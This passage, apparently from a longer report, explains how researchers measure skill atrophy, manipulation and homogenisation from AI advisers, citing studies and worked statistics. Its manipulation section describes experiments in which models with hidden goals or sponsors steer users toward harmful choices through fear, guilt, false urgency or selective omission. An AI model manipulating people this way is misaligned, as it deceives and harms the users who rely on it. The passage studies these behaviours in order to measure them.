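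Finally, the control groups differed in what they had instead of AI, and AI has more room to help where people would otherwise learn little. A novice support agent without AI may have nobody to show her a better reply, whereas a student in a mathematics class has a teacher and exercises designed to build the skill.

### Does sudden removal only measure disruption?

Poor results on an unaided test given right after the adviser is removed don't establish that people have lost skill, because they may just be out of practice at working without it, or annoyed. If someone swaps a carpenter's power saw for a handsaw, her first few cuts will be poor for the same reasons, even though she is no worse a carpenter.

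In the second trial by Liu and colleagues, both groups lost some form of help, which partly answers this objection. But losing a sidebar of tips is a much smaller change than losing an AI that does the work.

Delayed tests are a better answer. Fan describes a trial by Barcaui (2025) with 120 students, in which those who had studied with unrestricted chatbot use scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later. By then, any disruption from losing the chatbot should have worn off. Knowledge at Wharton reports a similar pattern in chess. Students who could ask an AI for help whenever they liked did worse in training than students who received AI tips at moments the system chose, and the difference persisted in tests weeks after the training ended. Since both groups had AI help, the study compares ways of giving that help and doesn't measure the effect of having it at all.

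Researchers could also measure how fast people recover. Suppose the adviser group is 10 points behind on the first unaided task. If the gap shrinks to 2 points by the tenth task, most of it came from the disruption of losing the adviser or from being out of practice, and a short refresher course would fix it. If the gap is still 10 points, people have lost the skill or never learned it.

Suddenly losing the adviser can disrupt doctors' work even if they have lost no skill, and that disruption can matter. When a hospital's system goes down, patients who arrive in the first hour are treated by doctors who may not have adjusted to working without it. A sudden unaided test is therefore the right one for planning against outages, but judging whether doctors have lost a skill also requires a later test.

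### From minutes to years

Most of these experiments involved less than two hours of AI use. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot say whether the effects would grow or fade with months of daily use. Both are plausible, since people might practise less each year until they have little skill left, or they might notice that they are slipping and adjust.

In the longest study, Strömberg and colleagues followed 26,811 secondary-school students in one Chinese county over 30 months, and compared changes in students' scores after they started using AI with those of students who never did. After six months, homework scores had risen by 18% and the time spent on an assignment had dropped from 64 to 45 minutes, but scores on monthly exams taken without AI had fallen by 20%. Scores on the high-stakes entrance exams fell by 18% for college and 24% for high school, though these losses took about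 two years to reach their full size.

If these figures are right, short experiments can badly underestimate the harm, because the loss was small in the first month. The losses were concentrated among the roughly 80% of AI users who finished homework suspiciously fast. Students who used AI but spent as long on homework as non-users lost little, much like the Middlebury students who asked for explanations.

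There are good reasons to be cautious about the size of the effect. Students were not randomly assigned to use AI, and a student may start using it in the same month that he loses interest in school. The drop in monthly exam scores is 1.4 standard deviations, whereas Contractor and Reyes cite a median effect of 0.10 across 747 randomised trials in education. Strömberg and colleagues explain that averaging over many subjects inflates the number and that it would be about half as large for a single subject, which is still enormous. The estimated loss from five months of use fell from around 25% in early 2023, when it was largest, to around 16% by June 2025, although AI tools improved a great deal over that period. Strömberg and colleagues think this is a sign that students and teachers are adapting. That may be true, but the decline is a little surprising if copying homework is the main cause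 of the loss.

Fan describes similar evidence from a study by Rismanchian and colleagues, which covered 3.2 million interactions on a mathematics platform. After ChatGPT's release, students spent less time on problems that are easy to hand to an AI. Their later scores on supervised tests fell, while their unsupervised scores rose. FutureEd reports that the changes grew steadily over nearly three years and appeared only in problems of this kind. The platform has no record of who used AI, but it is hard to think of another cause that would affect only those problems.

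Together, these studies make it likely that students who use AI to avoid homework learn less over the years. They provide much less evidence about adults, who already have the skills and often have a reason to keep them.

A long trial with adults would have to be large. Fan suggests planning for effects of 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations, smaller than those in most short experiments, because people in ordinary life use AI in many different ways. A simple trial needs about 16 ÷ d² people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d standard deviations. That is 400 per group for an effect of 0.2 and 1,600 for 0.1, before allowing for dropouts.

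### Testing professionals regularly

Until such trials exist, employers could test their own staff. Oktar and colleagues suggest assessing professionals at regular intervals, both with and without access to the adviser.

For example, a hospital might give its radiologists 40 scans every year, half with the adviser and half without, assigned at random so that neither half is easier on average. Suppose that over two years the average score with the adviser rises from 88% to 93%, while the average without it falls from 80% to 73%. The hospital should measure atrophy by the fall from 80% to 73%. The gap between the two averages, which has grown from 8 points to 20, is a poor measure because it would also grow if the adviser improved and the radiologists stayed the same.

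Even that fall might not be due to the adviser, because the new scans may be harder to read or experienced radiologists may have left. To find out how much of the fall the adviser caused, the hospital needs a comparison group, such as departments that get the adviser a year later.

Some decisions don't depend on the cause of a low score. If radiologists need to get at least 75% right for patients to be safe during an outage, then 73% is too low, and the hospital should arrange more practice without the adviser. I think this is the strongest case for regular testing, because it requires no control group and every hospital needs to know anyway whether its radiologists can work safely during an outage.

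The tests might prevent some of the loss they measure. Strömberg and colleagues cite research showing that practice tests improve memory more than passive study does. Twenty unaided scans a year are surely too few to maintain a radiologist's skill, but a few each week might help.

Regular testing also has drawbacks. Oktar and colleagues warn that collecting more data on professionals reduces their privacy. A radiologist who expects a bad result to affect her pay may also prepare for the test in a way that hides how she would do on an ordinary day. Fan recommends that a research group, rather than the people who give out grades, hold students' results. The same rule would make sense in a hospital, with an exception for results so poor that patients are at risk.

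## Manipulation: measuring attempts and effects

Unlike atrophy, which can follow from good advice, manipulation is a fault in the adviser. Researchers measure a model's propensity, which is how often it behaves manipulatively, and its efficacy, which is how much its influence changes people's beliefs or actions.

### Telling manipulation apart from other influence

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) use "persuasion" for any influence aimed at changing what people believe or do, and "manipulation" for persuasion that deliberately bypasses or weakens a person's capacity to reason. The examples below involve a hypothetical adviser that promotes a savings account called Alpha.

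| Influence | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rational persuasion | Gives relevant facts and sound reasons, with open aims | The adviser admits that it promotes Alpha, compares interest rates and lists the fees |
| Manipulation | Bypasses or weakens reasoning, for example through fear or guilt | It tells a father that parents who love their children have already switched |
| Deception | Deliberately causes a false belief (a special case of manipulation) | It denies that Alpha has a withdrawal fee |
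| Coercion | Removes options by force | It blocks transfers to any other account |
| Nudging | Changes how the options are arranged | It lists Alpha first |

In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) instead contrasts persuasion, which offers reasons that people can inspect and reject, with manipulation, which deceives them. Under that definition, it is unclear whether a guilt trip without a false claim would count as manipulation. The broader definition suits evaluators better, because a model can exploit a parent's guilt without saying anything false.

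The word "deliberately" is harder to apply because nobody can directly observe a language model's intentions. Experimenters usually supply the intention by giving the model a hidden goal. Their results apply best to chatbots that a company has instructed in this way, and are weaker evidence about models that learned to manipulate during training.

### An honest adviser with a hidden sponsor

Akbulut and colleagues separate two kinds of harm. Process harm is the wrong done to a person's reasoning, and every manipulative attempt involves it, even one that fails. Outcome harm occurs only if the attempt works and leaves the person worse off. A chatbot that frightens a smoker into quitting with invented statistics does process harm and improves his health. (The EU's AI Act looks mainly at outcomes, since it bans manipulative techniques only where significant harm results or is likely.)

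The distinction between manipulation and persuasion is harder to apply when everything an adviser says is true. For example, it might tell a policymaker four real advantages of its developer's payments service but omit a rival that costs half as much. One could argue that this is ordinary persuasion, because the policymaker's capacity to reason is intact, she weighs the four advantages correctly, and lawyers present one-sided evidence every day.

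But a judge knows that the lawyer is an advocate, and hears the other side too. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, similarly point out that buyers are sceptical of advertising because they know the advertiser wants to sell something. The policymaker has no such warning. If she knew about the sponsor, she would probably look for rivals herself, so hiding the sponsor prevents that check. This seems enough to call the concealment manipulation. If the adviser omitted the rival only because its training data rarely mentioned it, the advice would be biased and just as expensive, but nobody would have set out to subvert her judgment.

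Whether there is outcome harm depends on what she does next. She loses nothing by choosing the sponsor's service if it really is the best one, but if it only does the same job as the rival, her ministry pays twice as much as it needed to.

The harm also depends on how long the mistake lasts. *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2025) models a platform that uses AI to learn which products have features that make them look better than they are, called "glossiness". In the model, AI benefits consumers if the glossiness wears off quickly and harms them if it lasts. A larger choice of products can make consumers worse off, because the platform has more glossy, low-quality ones to show.

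### Google DeepMind's experiments

Akbulut and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, tested Gemini 3 Pro in nine studies with 10,101 participants. The studies covered public policy, finance and health, each in the UK, the US and India.

Participants first gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100. Chance then decided what happened next:

- **Explicit steering:** they chatted with a model that had a hidden goal and instructions to use specific manipulative cues.
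- **Non-explicit steering:** they chatted with a model that had the same kind of hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate. Its prompt told it not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation.
- **Control:** they read information cards, which also favoured one side.

Chats lasted at least five turns. Participants then gave their view again and decided whether to act on it.

| Domain | Choice | Commitment in principle | Commitment with money |
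|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Support or oppose a policy, such as live facial recognition by police | Sign a petition | Donate part of a bonus to a campaign group |
| Finance | Split a hypothetical sum between a stable fund and a risky one | Talk to a professional adviser | Stake an extra bonus on the chosen split |
| Health | Choose between two supplements, the more effective of which carries more risk | Talk to a health adviser | Give up part of a bonus for a trial supply |

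There were two measures of belief change. Someone who started out neutral or on the model's side had a "strengthened" belief if they moved at least half of the remaining distance to the model's end of the scale, for example from 60 to 80 out of 100. Someone who started on the other side had a "flipped" belief if they crossed the midpoint.

### An odds ratio, step by step

The study reports its effects as odds ratios. The odds of an outcome are the number of people who had it divided by the number who did not. These are the figures for strengthened beliefs in finance:

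| | Strengthened | Not strengthened | Share | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit steering | 316 | 328 | 49% | 0.963 |
| Information cards | 99 | 489 | 17% | 0.202 |

odds ratio = (316 ÷ 328) ÷ (99 ÷ 489) = 4.76

An odds ratio of 1 would mean that the chat and the cards did equally well. The 95% confidence interval here runs from 3.65 to 6.21, so chance is a poor explanation for the difference. People were 2.9 times as likely to strengthen their belief (49% versus 17%). The odds ratio of 4.76 is higher because odds ratios and ratios of shares are close only when the outcome is rare.

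Each cell below gives the odds ratio for explicit steering, followed by the one for non-explicit steering.

| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthened belief | 1.46 / 1.39 | 4.76 / 3.53 | 1.04 / 0.73 |
| Flipped belief | 2.10 / 1.83 | 3.44 / 3.05 | 1.42 / 0.79 |
| Commitment in principle | 1.34 / 1.25 | 1.20 / 1.16 | 1.07 / 1.05 |
| Commitment with money | 1.25 / 1.25 | 1.52 / 1.38 | 1.16 / 1.02 |

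In policy and finance, both AI conditions changed beliefs more than the cards did. The effects on behaviour were smaller. In policy, the AI conditions reliably increased petition signing but not donations. In finance, they increased the share of people who staked money but not the share who asked for professional advice.

The model looks weakest in health, but this is partly because the health cards were so convincing. They took the form of reviews from a focus group, and 58% of the people who read them strengthened their belief, compared with 17% in finance. With explicit steering, the share was 59% in health and 49% in finance. So the model moved at least as many people in health by this measure, and merely had less of an advantage over the cards. (Participants also found it more repetitive and less knowledgeable in health, possibly because of its safety training.)

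Because the cards were also one-sided, all the odds ratios in the table measure what a conversation adds to slanted reading material, not how far the model moved people from where they would have been with balanced information.

Results also varied by country. Participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, while the UK and the US differed from each other in 5 of 12. In health and policy, Indian participants were more likely to commit to an action even though fewer of them had strengthened their beliefs. However, these comparisons pool all three conditions, including the one in which people only read cards. People in India therefore responded differently to the exercise as a whole, which is weak evidence that they are easier or harder to manipulate.

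### More manipulative cues, similar effects

To measure propensity, an LLM judge looked for eight cues in the model's replies:

- appeals to fear
- appeals to guilt
- maligning an out-group
- false promises
- false urgency or scarcity
- pressure to conform
- sowing doubt about the people and institutions around the user
- sowing doubt about the user's own perception

Akbulut and colleagues did this only for public policy, the domain in which they had validated the judge. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of replies under explicit steering and 8.8% under non-explicit steering.

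People under explicit steering changed their minds only slightly more often than those under non-explicit steering, which is evidence against cues driving the effects. In policy, 56% of those who could strengthen their belief did so under explicit steering, compared with 55% under non-explicit steering. The shares who donated were 14.7% and 14.6%. The difference in flipped beliefs was somewhat larger but could easily be due to chance.

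One plausible reason is that ordinary arguments did most of the persuading in both conditions. Some cues may also put people off. Conversations in which the model appealed to fear or guilt were less likely to end in agreement with it, while those in which it maligned an out-group or sowed doubt about the user's surroundings were more likely to. These are only correlations, though. A model may appeal to guilt because the user is already resisting, and that resistance would then explain both the appeal and the failure to persuade.

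Manipulative instructions sometimes help. In finance, explicit steering strengthened the beliefs of 49% of people, compared with 42% for non-explicit steering, a difference that chance is unlikely to explain. In health, explicit steering did better on both measures of belief. Nobody counted the cues in those two domains, so the evidence that propensity fails to predict efficacy comes from one model, two prompts and one domain. A stronger test would compare many models with different cue rates.

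The cue rates are uncertain because the judge was right only 57% of the time on a set of difficult examples, though it was right about 95% of the time on clear ones. The rates also depend on the users, rising to 64.5% and 22.3% when the users were simulated. The simulations included a model whose only task was to help the user decide, and 1.9% of its replies contained a cue. The 8.8% figure comes from a model with a hidden goal, so it doesn't measure how often Gemini manipulates people in everyday use.

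A more basic limitation is that none of the eight cues covers selective omission, so the policymaker's adviser could score zero.

### Covertly misaligned advisers

Sabour and colleagues studied a situation closer to the case of the hidden sponsor. Their 233 participants each considered three hypothetical decisions, either about purchases, such as a fitness tracker, or about emotional problems, such as a conflict with a friend. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. Among the harmful trackers, one resembled a scam, one was overpriced, and one was cheap but came with a subscription that would eventually exceed the budget.

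Participants rated the options, talked to one of three advisers for at least ten turns, and rated the options again. All three advisers ran on GPT-4o. The first tried to help, the second had a hidden goal of promoting a particular harmful option, and the third had the same goal plus a list of psychological tactics.

| | Neutral | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved to a harmful option (purchases) | 28.3% or 35.8% | 61.4% or 62.3% | 59.6% |
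| Moved to a harmful option (emotional) | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Moved to the best option (purchases) | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Moved to the best option (emotional) | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |
| Found the adviser helpful (purchases) | 97.5% | 86.8% | 78.9% |
| Found the adviser helpful (emotional) | 87.1% | 86.4% | 75.6% |

(Where a cell has two figures, the paper's results section gives the first and its abstract the second.)

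The hidden goal roughly doubled the rate of harmful shifts in purchasing decisions and tripled it in emotional decisions. Adding tactics made little difference, which fits the policy results from Google DeepMind. A company would not need expertise in psychology to misuse an adviser in this way.

Most people found the misaligned advisers helpful, so approval was a poor warning sign here, as it was in the logs of Claude conversations. But it did give some warning. For purchases, the adviser with tactics scored almost 19 points below the neutral one. Without being asked, 28.9% of its users mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 13.2% for the adviser with the simpler hidden goal. People seem to notice heavy-handed tactics more easily than a subtle bias.

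The tactics were mostly pleasant. Among replies about emotional problems, 45.8% used what the study calls "pleasure induction" and only 5.1% used guilt trips. An evaluator who looked only for fear, guilt and pressure would have missed many of the tactics.

The experiment measures outcome harm better than Google DeepMind's, because the researchers designed each decision to have a best option. Still, the products had no brand names and nobody spent money. People may be more careful with their own savings, or check a real product's reviews before buying it.

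### One conversation or eight weeks

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion. In three, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 and then discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader, without being told which.

| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved | AI's lead over them |
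|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

The debaters, who included four world champions, helped choose the topics and had paid time to prepare. They lost to the AI, and lost again after about eight hours of coaching with it. They matched the AI only when it had to keep its messages as short as theirs and write as slowly as they did.

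In the fourth experiment, participants could donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and professional fundraisers raised it by 6.6 pence.

AI's persuasive advantage seems to come from the quantity of information it offers. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, but only about 12 when it was slowed down. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and participants mostly could not tell when a partner was making things up. This influence is hard to classify because offering facts is the standard method of rational persuasion, but people can't properly scrutinise 37 claims in a quarter of an hour.

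In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied ordinary use instead. They built a chatbot, and 3,160 people used it for a month before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against each user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the topic fitted the conversation. The other participants used an unmodified chatbot, and at the end some of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their mind on the same issue.

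The open conversation moved support for a monthly payment of $1,500 by 21 percentage points. Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved it by 1 point, which could be due to chance. On a fuller scale of attitudes, the effects were 0.36 and 0.034 standard deviations.

These two conditions differ in both setting and openness, and another experiment on the same platform helps separate their effects. Participants were paid to discuss social media with the chatbot. For half of them, the chatbot had a hidden instruction to present social media favourably.

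| Setting | Persuasion | Effect (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of ordinary use | Hidden | 0.034 |
| The same, estimated for people the chatbot actually reached | Hidden | 0.068 |
| Assigned conversation about social media | Hidden | 0.168 |
| Assigned conversation about basic income | Open | 0.36 |

When persuasion was hidden in both settings, an assigned conversation had about five times the effect of ordinary use. The setting therefore seems to matter a great deal, though the comparison is rough because the topics differ. Open persuasion had an even larger effect, probably because a chatbot that doesn't have to hide its aim can argue at length. A typical hidden conversation contained 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in the open chat.

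In ordinary use, four in ten users in the hidden-persuasion group never saw a mention of basic income, even after Velez and colleagues added features to encourage talk about the economy. Timing may also explain some of the gap. Velez and colleagues measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while other users might have last read about basic income weeks before. Effects in the British experiments faded from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months.

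Users with the hidden persuader also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using or recommend it.

Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the huge effects found in studies have not shown up in the real world. The eight-week experiment suggests that this is because even a chatbot that is excellent at persuasion may rarely get the chance to persuade anyone. For political opinions, this is fairly reassuring.

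This result is much less reassuring for advice. A chatbot has to wait for someone to bring up basic income, but a person who asks which pension to choose has already raised the topic, wants a recommendation and may act on it that day. An adviser with a hidden sponsor would therefore work under conditions closer to those of the assigned conversations. The trial by Herdagdelen and colleagues, in which an agent's hidden lean shifted analysts' choices by 72 points, is probably a better guide to such cases than the results from eight weeks of passing remarks.

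However, an adviser can seem convincing without changing behaviour. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Cheung, 2026), participants discussed a donation with an AI adviser or another person, or received no advice. They found the AI more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but donations did not differ between the groups. The AI fundraiser in Britain had explicit instructions to persuade, which may explain the different result.

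### Measuring harm without causing it

Researchers are not allowed to trick people into losing their savings, so experiments on manipulation use small or imaginary stakes. In Google DeepMind's research, the supplements, funds and campaign groups were fictitious, and participants had to pass a quiz about the deception before they left. Sabour and colleagues excluded people with reported physical or mental health conditions.

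These precautions are right, but they bias the results in an unknown direction. Studies could underestimate the effects of manipulation because they exclude people who might be especially easy to manipulate. They could also overestimate the effects, since participants have little to lose and may follow advice they would resist outside the study.

One way around the problem is to invent a decision with a known right answer. *The Illusion of Choice* describes such a task, in which an AI system answered from retrieved documents. When researchers planted corrupted sources and told the system to reframe the evidence, the accuracy of people's decisions fell by up to 50 percentage points. Another option is to steer people between choices that are equally good for them, as Herdagdelen and colleagues did. Researchers could also give a random half of an existing product's users more protection, such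 as a notice about sponsors, and attribute any harm this prevents to the product.

Experiments that mislead people also need a reliable way to undo the effect. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had AI systems argue for or against a conspiracy theory that participants were unsure about. They found that later corrections reversed the effect of the misleading arguments, which is somewhat encouraging.

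### When does a changed mind show manipulation?

Good advisers often change people's minds. In the conspiracy experiments, AI could raise belief or lower it substantially, so one could not tell from the amount of change whether people had been misled or informed. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge this and call their measure "persuasive efficacy", because it includes people who were persuaded by a good argument.

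This is a serious objection to treating any of the effects above as a measure of manipulation. Comparing explicit with non-explicit steering partly addresses it, since both models had a hidden goal but only one was instructed to manipulate. In public policy, the instructions added almost nothing to the effect. But if hiding the goal is itself manipulative, both models were manipulating people, and the comparison can't measure the effect of the hidden goal.

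A better test would check whether the influence survives when people learn what the adviser hid. Imagine an experiment on home insurance in which one insurer sponsors the adviser:

| What the adviser does | Share who choose the sponsor's policy |
|---|---|
| Compares all the policies fairly | 25% |
| Gives only true points in the sponsor's favour and hides the sponsor | 55% |
| Gives the same points but names the sponsor | 40% |
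| Gives the same points, names the sponsor and mentions a cheaper rival | 27% |

The share is 30 points higher with the hidden sponsor than in a fair comparison. Naming the sponsor removes 15 of those points, and also mentioning the rival removes another 13. So 28 of the 30 points depended on what people did not know, and only 2 came from arguments they still accepted when they knew more. If the share had stayed at 55% in all three sponsored groups, the adviser would have persuaded people with reasons they endorsed, and the case for calling the effect manipulation would be weak.

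The test has a flaw, because a warning can make people too suspicious. If the share fell to 15% in the last group, some people would be rejecting a policy they would have chosen after a fair comparison. Researchers could detect this by including cases in which the sponsor's policy is the best and checking how many people still choose it.

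## Homogenisation: measuring whether people and decisions grow alike

An AI adviser can make its users more alike without manipulating any of them, because it gives them all similar advice. To detect this homogenisation, an evaluator has to compare many people.

### Four kinds of similarity

Researchers use the word "homogenisation" for at least four things. In the examples below, the people are opening cafés.

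| What becomes similar | What to compare | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model outputs | Answers from many separate conversations | A chatbot suggests the same three names to everyone |
| People's work while they use a model | Work by users and by a control group | Owners who ask a chatbot give their cafés more similar names |
| Beliefs that persist without the model | Unaided answers weeks or months later | Those owners come to share one idea of what makes a good name |
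| Decisions about the same individuals | One person's results from many decision-makers | Every bank refuses the same owner a loan |

Evidence for one kind of homogenisation does not establish the next. A chatbot may suggest the same three names to every café owner, but the owners may dislike all three. Owners who do use them may forget the chatbot's reasoning within a week and judge names as they always have. Even if loan officers came to share beliefs about cafés, they would not all refuse the same owner a loan as long as some banks take more risks than others. And banks that use the same scoring software could all refuse the same person even if their staff disagree with one another.

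### Measuring the variety in a pool of ideas

Suppose ten officials each propose a way to slow traffic outside a school. The simplest measure of variety is the share of distinct ideas, which is the number of different proposals divided by the total. It counts two slightly different speed bumps as either one idea or two.

Average pairwise distance captures degrees of similarity. Researchers convert each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and average the distance between embeddings over all pairs. The distance is usually 1 minus the cosine similarity, so it is 0 for embeddings that point in the same direction and 1 for unrelated ones.

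In *The Vendi Score* (2022), Friedman and Dieng proposed a measure that reads as an effective number. A pool with a score of 5 is as varied as five completely different items. The calculation has four steps:

1. Rate the similarity of every pair of items from 0 to 1 and put the ratings in a square matrix. Each item has a similarity of 1 to itself.
2. Divide every entry by the number of items, n.
3. Find the eigenvalues (λ) of this matrix. They add up to 1, like shares. If the pool consists of groups of identical items with nothing in common between groups, each eigenvalue above zero is one group's share of the pool.
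4. Calculate the entropy of the eigenvalues, which is higher when the shares are more even, and take its exponential:

Vendi score = exp(−Σ λ log λ)

The score runs from 1, when all items are identical, to n, the number of items, when they are completely dissimilar (*Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, 2026). Partial similarity also lowers the score, so two proposals with a similarity of 0.5 have a score of about 1.75.

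The measures can disagree. In this table, any two different proposals have a similarity of 0.

| The ten proposals | Share distinct | Average pairwise distance | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the same | 10% | 0 | 1 |
| Five speed bumps, five crossing guards | 20% | 0.56 | 2 |
| Seven speed bumps, three one-off ideas | 40% | 0.53 | 2.6 |
| All different | 100% | 1 | 10 |

Average distance ranks the pool split evenly between two ideas above the pool with three unusual proposals, while the other measures rank them in the opposite order. A town looking for one unusual solution should therefore not rely on average distance.

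Both embedding measures match expert opinion fairly well. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) had five experts compare the diversity of research proposals written by groups of AI agents. The Vendi score matched the experts' judgements in 87% of comparisons, and average pairwise distance did in 81%.

A diversity score is hard to interpret without a comparison. *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026) reports that 73 websites scored 12.0, equivalent to about 12 distinct designs, on a version of the Vendi score that gives more weight to common items. This score alone can't show whether AI made the sites more alike, because websites built without AI might also repeat a few layouts. The comparison pool should be the same size, because larger pools contain more repeats. It should also use the same part of each page, since the score for these 73 sites rose to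 16.3 when the researchers used only a shallow crop of each page.

### Why embeddings can exaggerate the gap

*A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (Deng, Brucks and Toubia, 2026) compares ideas from 99 people and 99 separate GPT-4o sessions, each asked for ten fitness products. A language model sorted every idea by the area of fitness, the psychological need it met and the form of the product. The people's ideas covered 208 of the 810 possible combinations, while GPT-4o's covered 89.

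Deng and colleagues used categories because embeddings respond to wording as well as meaning. Two people both suggested eating more fruit, but they worded it differently, and their embeddings had a similarity of only 0.37. Two of the model's ideas, a smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope, had a similarity of 0.71, largely because both descriptions mentioned sensors, tracking and an app. Because people's wording varies more than a model's, embeddings make people's ideas look more varied than they are and the model's ideas look more alike. With embeddings, the standardised gap between people and GPT-4o was two to three times as large as with categories.

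The gap appeared on both kinds of measure, so it can't be due to wording alone, though differences in wording could explain part of its size. Whoever draws up the categories decides which differences count, so categories aren't neutral either.

Newer models may produce more similar ideas than older ones. In random groups of ten, people's first ideas covered an average of 14.3 of the 28 individual categories, GPT-4o's covered 8.7, and GPT-5.6 Sol's covered 4.2. The lowest possible number is 3, so ten sessions with the newer model began with almost the same idea.

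However, instructions made a large difference. When each GPT-4o session was given the persona of a randomly chosen ordinary person, such as a retired politician who had campaigned for library funding, the ideas covered 208 combinations, as many as the people's ideas did. Personas of well-known fitness entrepreneurs raised the number to only 164. Few people give a chatbot a persona, but many describe their own circumstances when they ask for advice, which might have a similar effect. If so, the answers to 99 identical requests are more alike than the answers real users get.

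### Experiments with people who write with AI

In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, Dong and Yakura (2026) tested whether similar suggestions lead to similar work. They asked 644 people, about half of them native English speakers, to write metaphors about experiences such as the most boring class they had ever sat through. One group worked alone. Another saw five metaphors from GPT-4o for each topic and could adopt, adapt or ignore them. The rest wrote their own metaphor before GPT-4o suggested ways to explain it.

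The researchers measured how similar each metaphor's embedding was to the average embedding of the other metaphors on the same topic in the same condition. Higher similarity means less variety.

| | Native speakers | Non-native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.421 | 0.398 |
| AI suggested metaphors | 0.457 | 0.451 |
| AI explained the writer's metaphor | 0.426 | 0.409 |

The AI's suggested metaphors made the pool of metaphors less varied, while its suggested explanations had no detectable effect on that variety, unsurprisingly, since the writers who received them had chosen a metaphor before they saw the AI's text. But when Dong and Yakura included the explanations in the embeddings, the texts in both AI groups were more similar than those of people who worked alone. Help with wording can therefore make people's writing styles more alike while their ideas stay varied.

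Individual writers had good reason to accept the AI's metaphors, even though this arrangement reduced the group's variety the most. Without knowing who had used AI, 351 evaluators rated the results on scales from 0 to 100. Suggested metaphors raised native speakers' ratings by 4.8 points for novelty and surprise and by 3.1 points for fit and explanation.

Using more than one assistant might reduce homogenisation. Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues (2026), in *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance*, had people write an argumentative essay and a creative one, with about five minutes for each. A language model extracted the main points, and the researchers compared the embeddings of points from different essays.

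| Assistance | Average similarity of main points |
|---|---|
| None | 0.735 |
| Claude or ChatGPT | 0.748 |
| Both, with different roles | 0.737 |

The increase with one assistant is small but unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.033). The evidence that two assistants were better than one is weaker (p = 0.065). The two assistants also had different instructions from each other. For argumentative essays, for example, one raised counterarguments and the other checked logic and evidence. The experiment can't separate the effect of a second model from that of different roles, and a single chatbot with both roles might do as well. Only 247 of the 419 recruits produced two usable essays, so the groups may also have differed in who remained.

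Whether AI makes student essays more alike depends on the feature measured. In *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?*, Inoshita, Omura and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini rewrite 1,375 student essays under three prompts. They also generated 1,375 essays from scratch, for a total of 6,875 texts including the originals. They then had GPT-5 score each text's structural features and compared how widely the scores varied.

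| Change in variance after rewriting | "Please improve" | Specific advice on structure | "Rewrite in your own way" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohesion (how well the parts connect) | −78% | −68% | −69% |
| Depth of argument | −47% | +89% | −52% |
| Number and integration of viewpoints | +30% | +4% | +46% |

Some of this convergence is improvement. With the "please improve" prompt, the least cohesive third of essays rose from an average of 2.1 out of 5 to 4.1, while the most cohesive third rose from 3.5 to 4.1. Essays with the same cohesion score can also argue for opposite conclusions. More interestingly, the prompt reversed the effect on depth of argument. No student used AI in this study, so it measures how a model changes essays but not which changes students would keep.

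Other experiments have found no narrowing. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) reports a small study in which stories written with help from varied AI personas were no more alike than stories written without AI. In the large experiment in *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (2024), seeing AI ideas made the group's ideas more varied but did not make individuals more creative.

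When people get ideas from the same chatbot, their work probably becomes somewhat more alike. The effect seems to depend on how early they see the suggestions and how much the suggestions differ between users, both of which developers can change.

### Does the similarity outlast the adviser?

People's ideas may remain more alike after they stop using the same AI. *When ChatGPT is gone* (2024) describes an experiment that tested people 30 days after they lost access to ChatGPT. They were no more creative than the control group by then, but their ideas were still more alike.

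*Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (2024) reports a more mixed result. People who had seen AI-written strategies for generating ideas later produced more similar ideas when working without AI, but people who had seen AI-written ideas did not. One plausible explanation is that people can apply a strategy to new problems but can't reuse an idea that is specific to one object.

Neither experiment measured beliefs. People who list the same uses for a brick may still disagree about religion or taxes. Evidence that an adviser persuades people isn't evidence that it makes their opinions more alike. If it moves everyone 10 points to the right on a political scale, their opinions are as spread out as before.

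For numerical judgments, one can calculate how much reliance on shared advice should reduce the spread. If everyone receives the same advice and gives it the same weight, w, then:

spread of final estimates = (1 − w) × spread of first estimates

Suppose many managers estimate how long the same project will take, and the standard deviation of their estimates is 12 days. If they all see the same advice and move three quarters of the way towards it, the standard deviation drops to 3 days. In practice, people weight advice differently, which usually leaves more disagreement than this.

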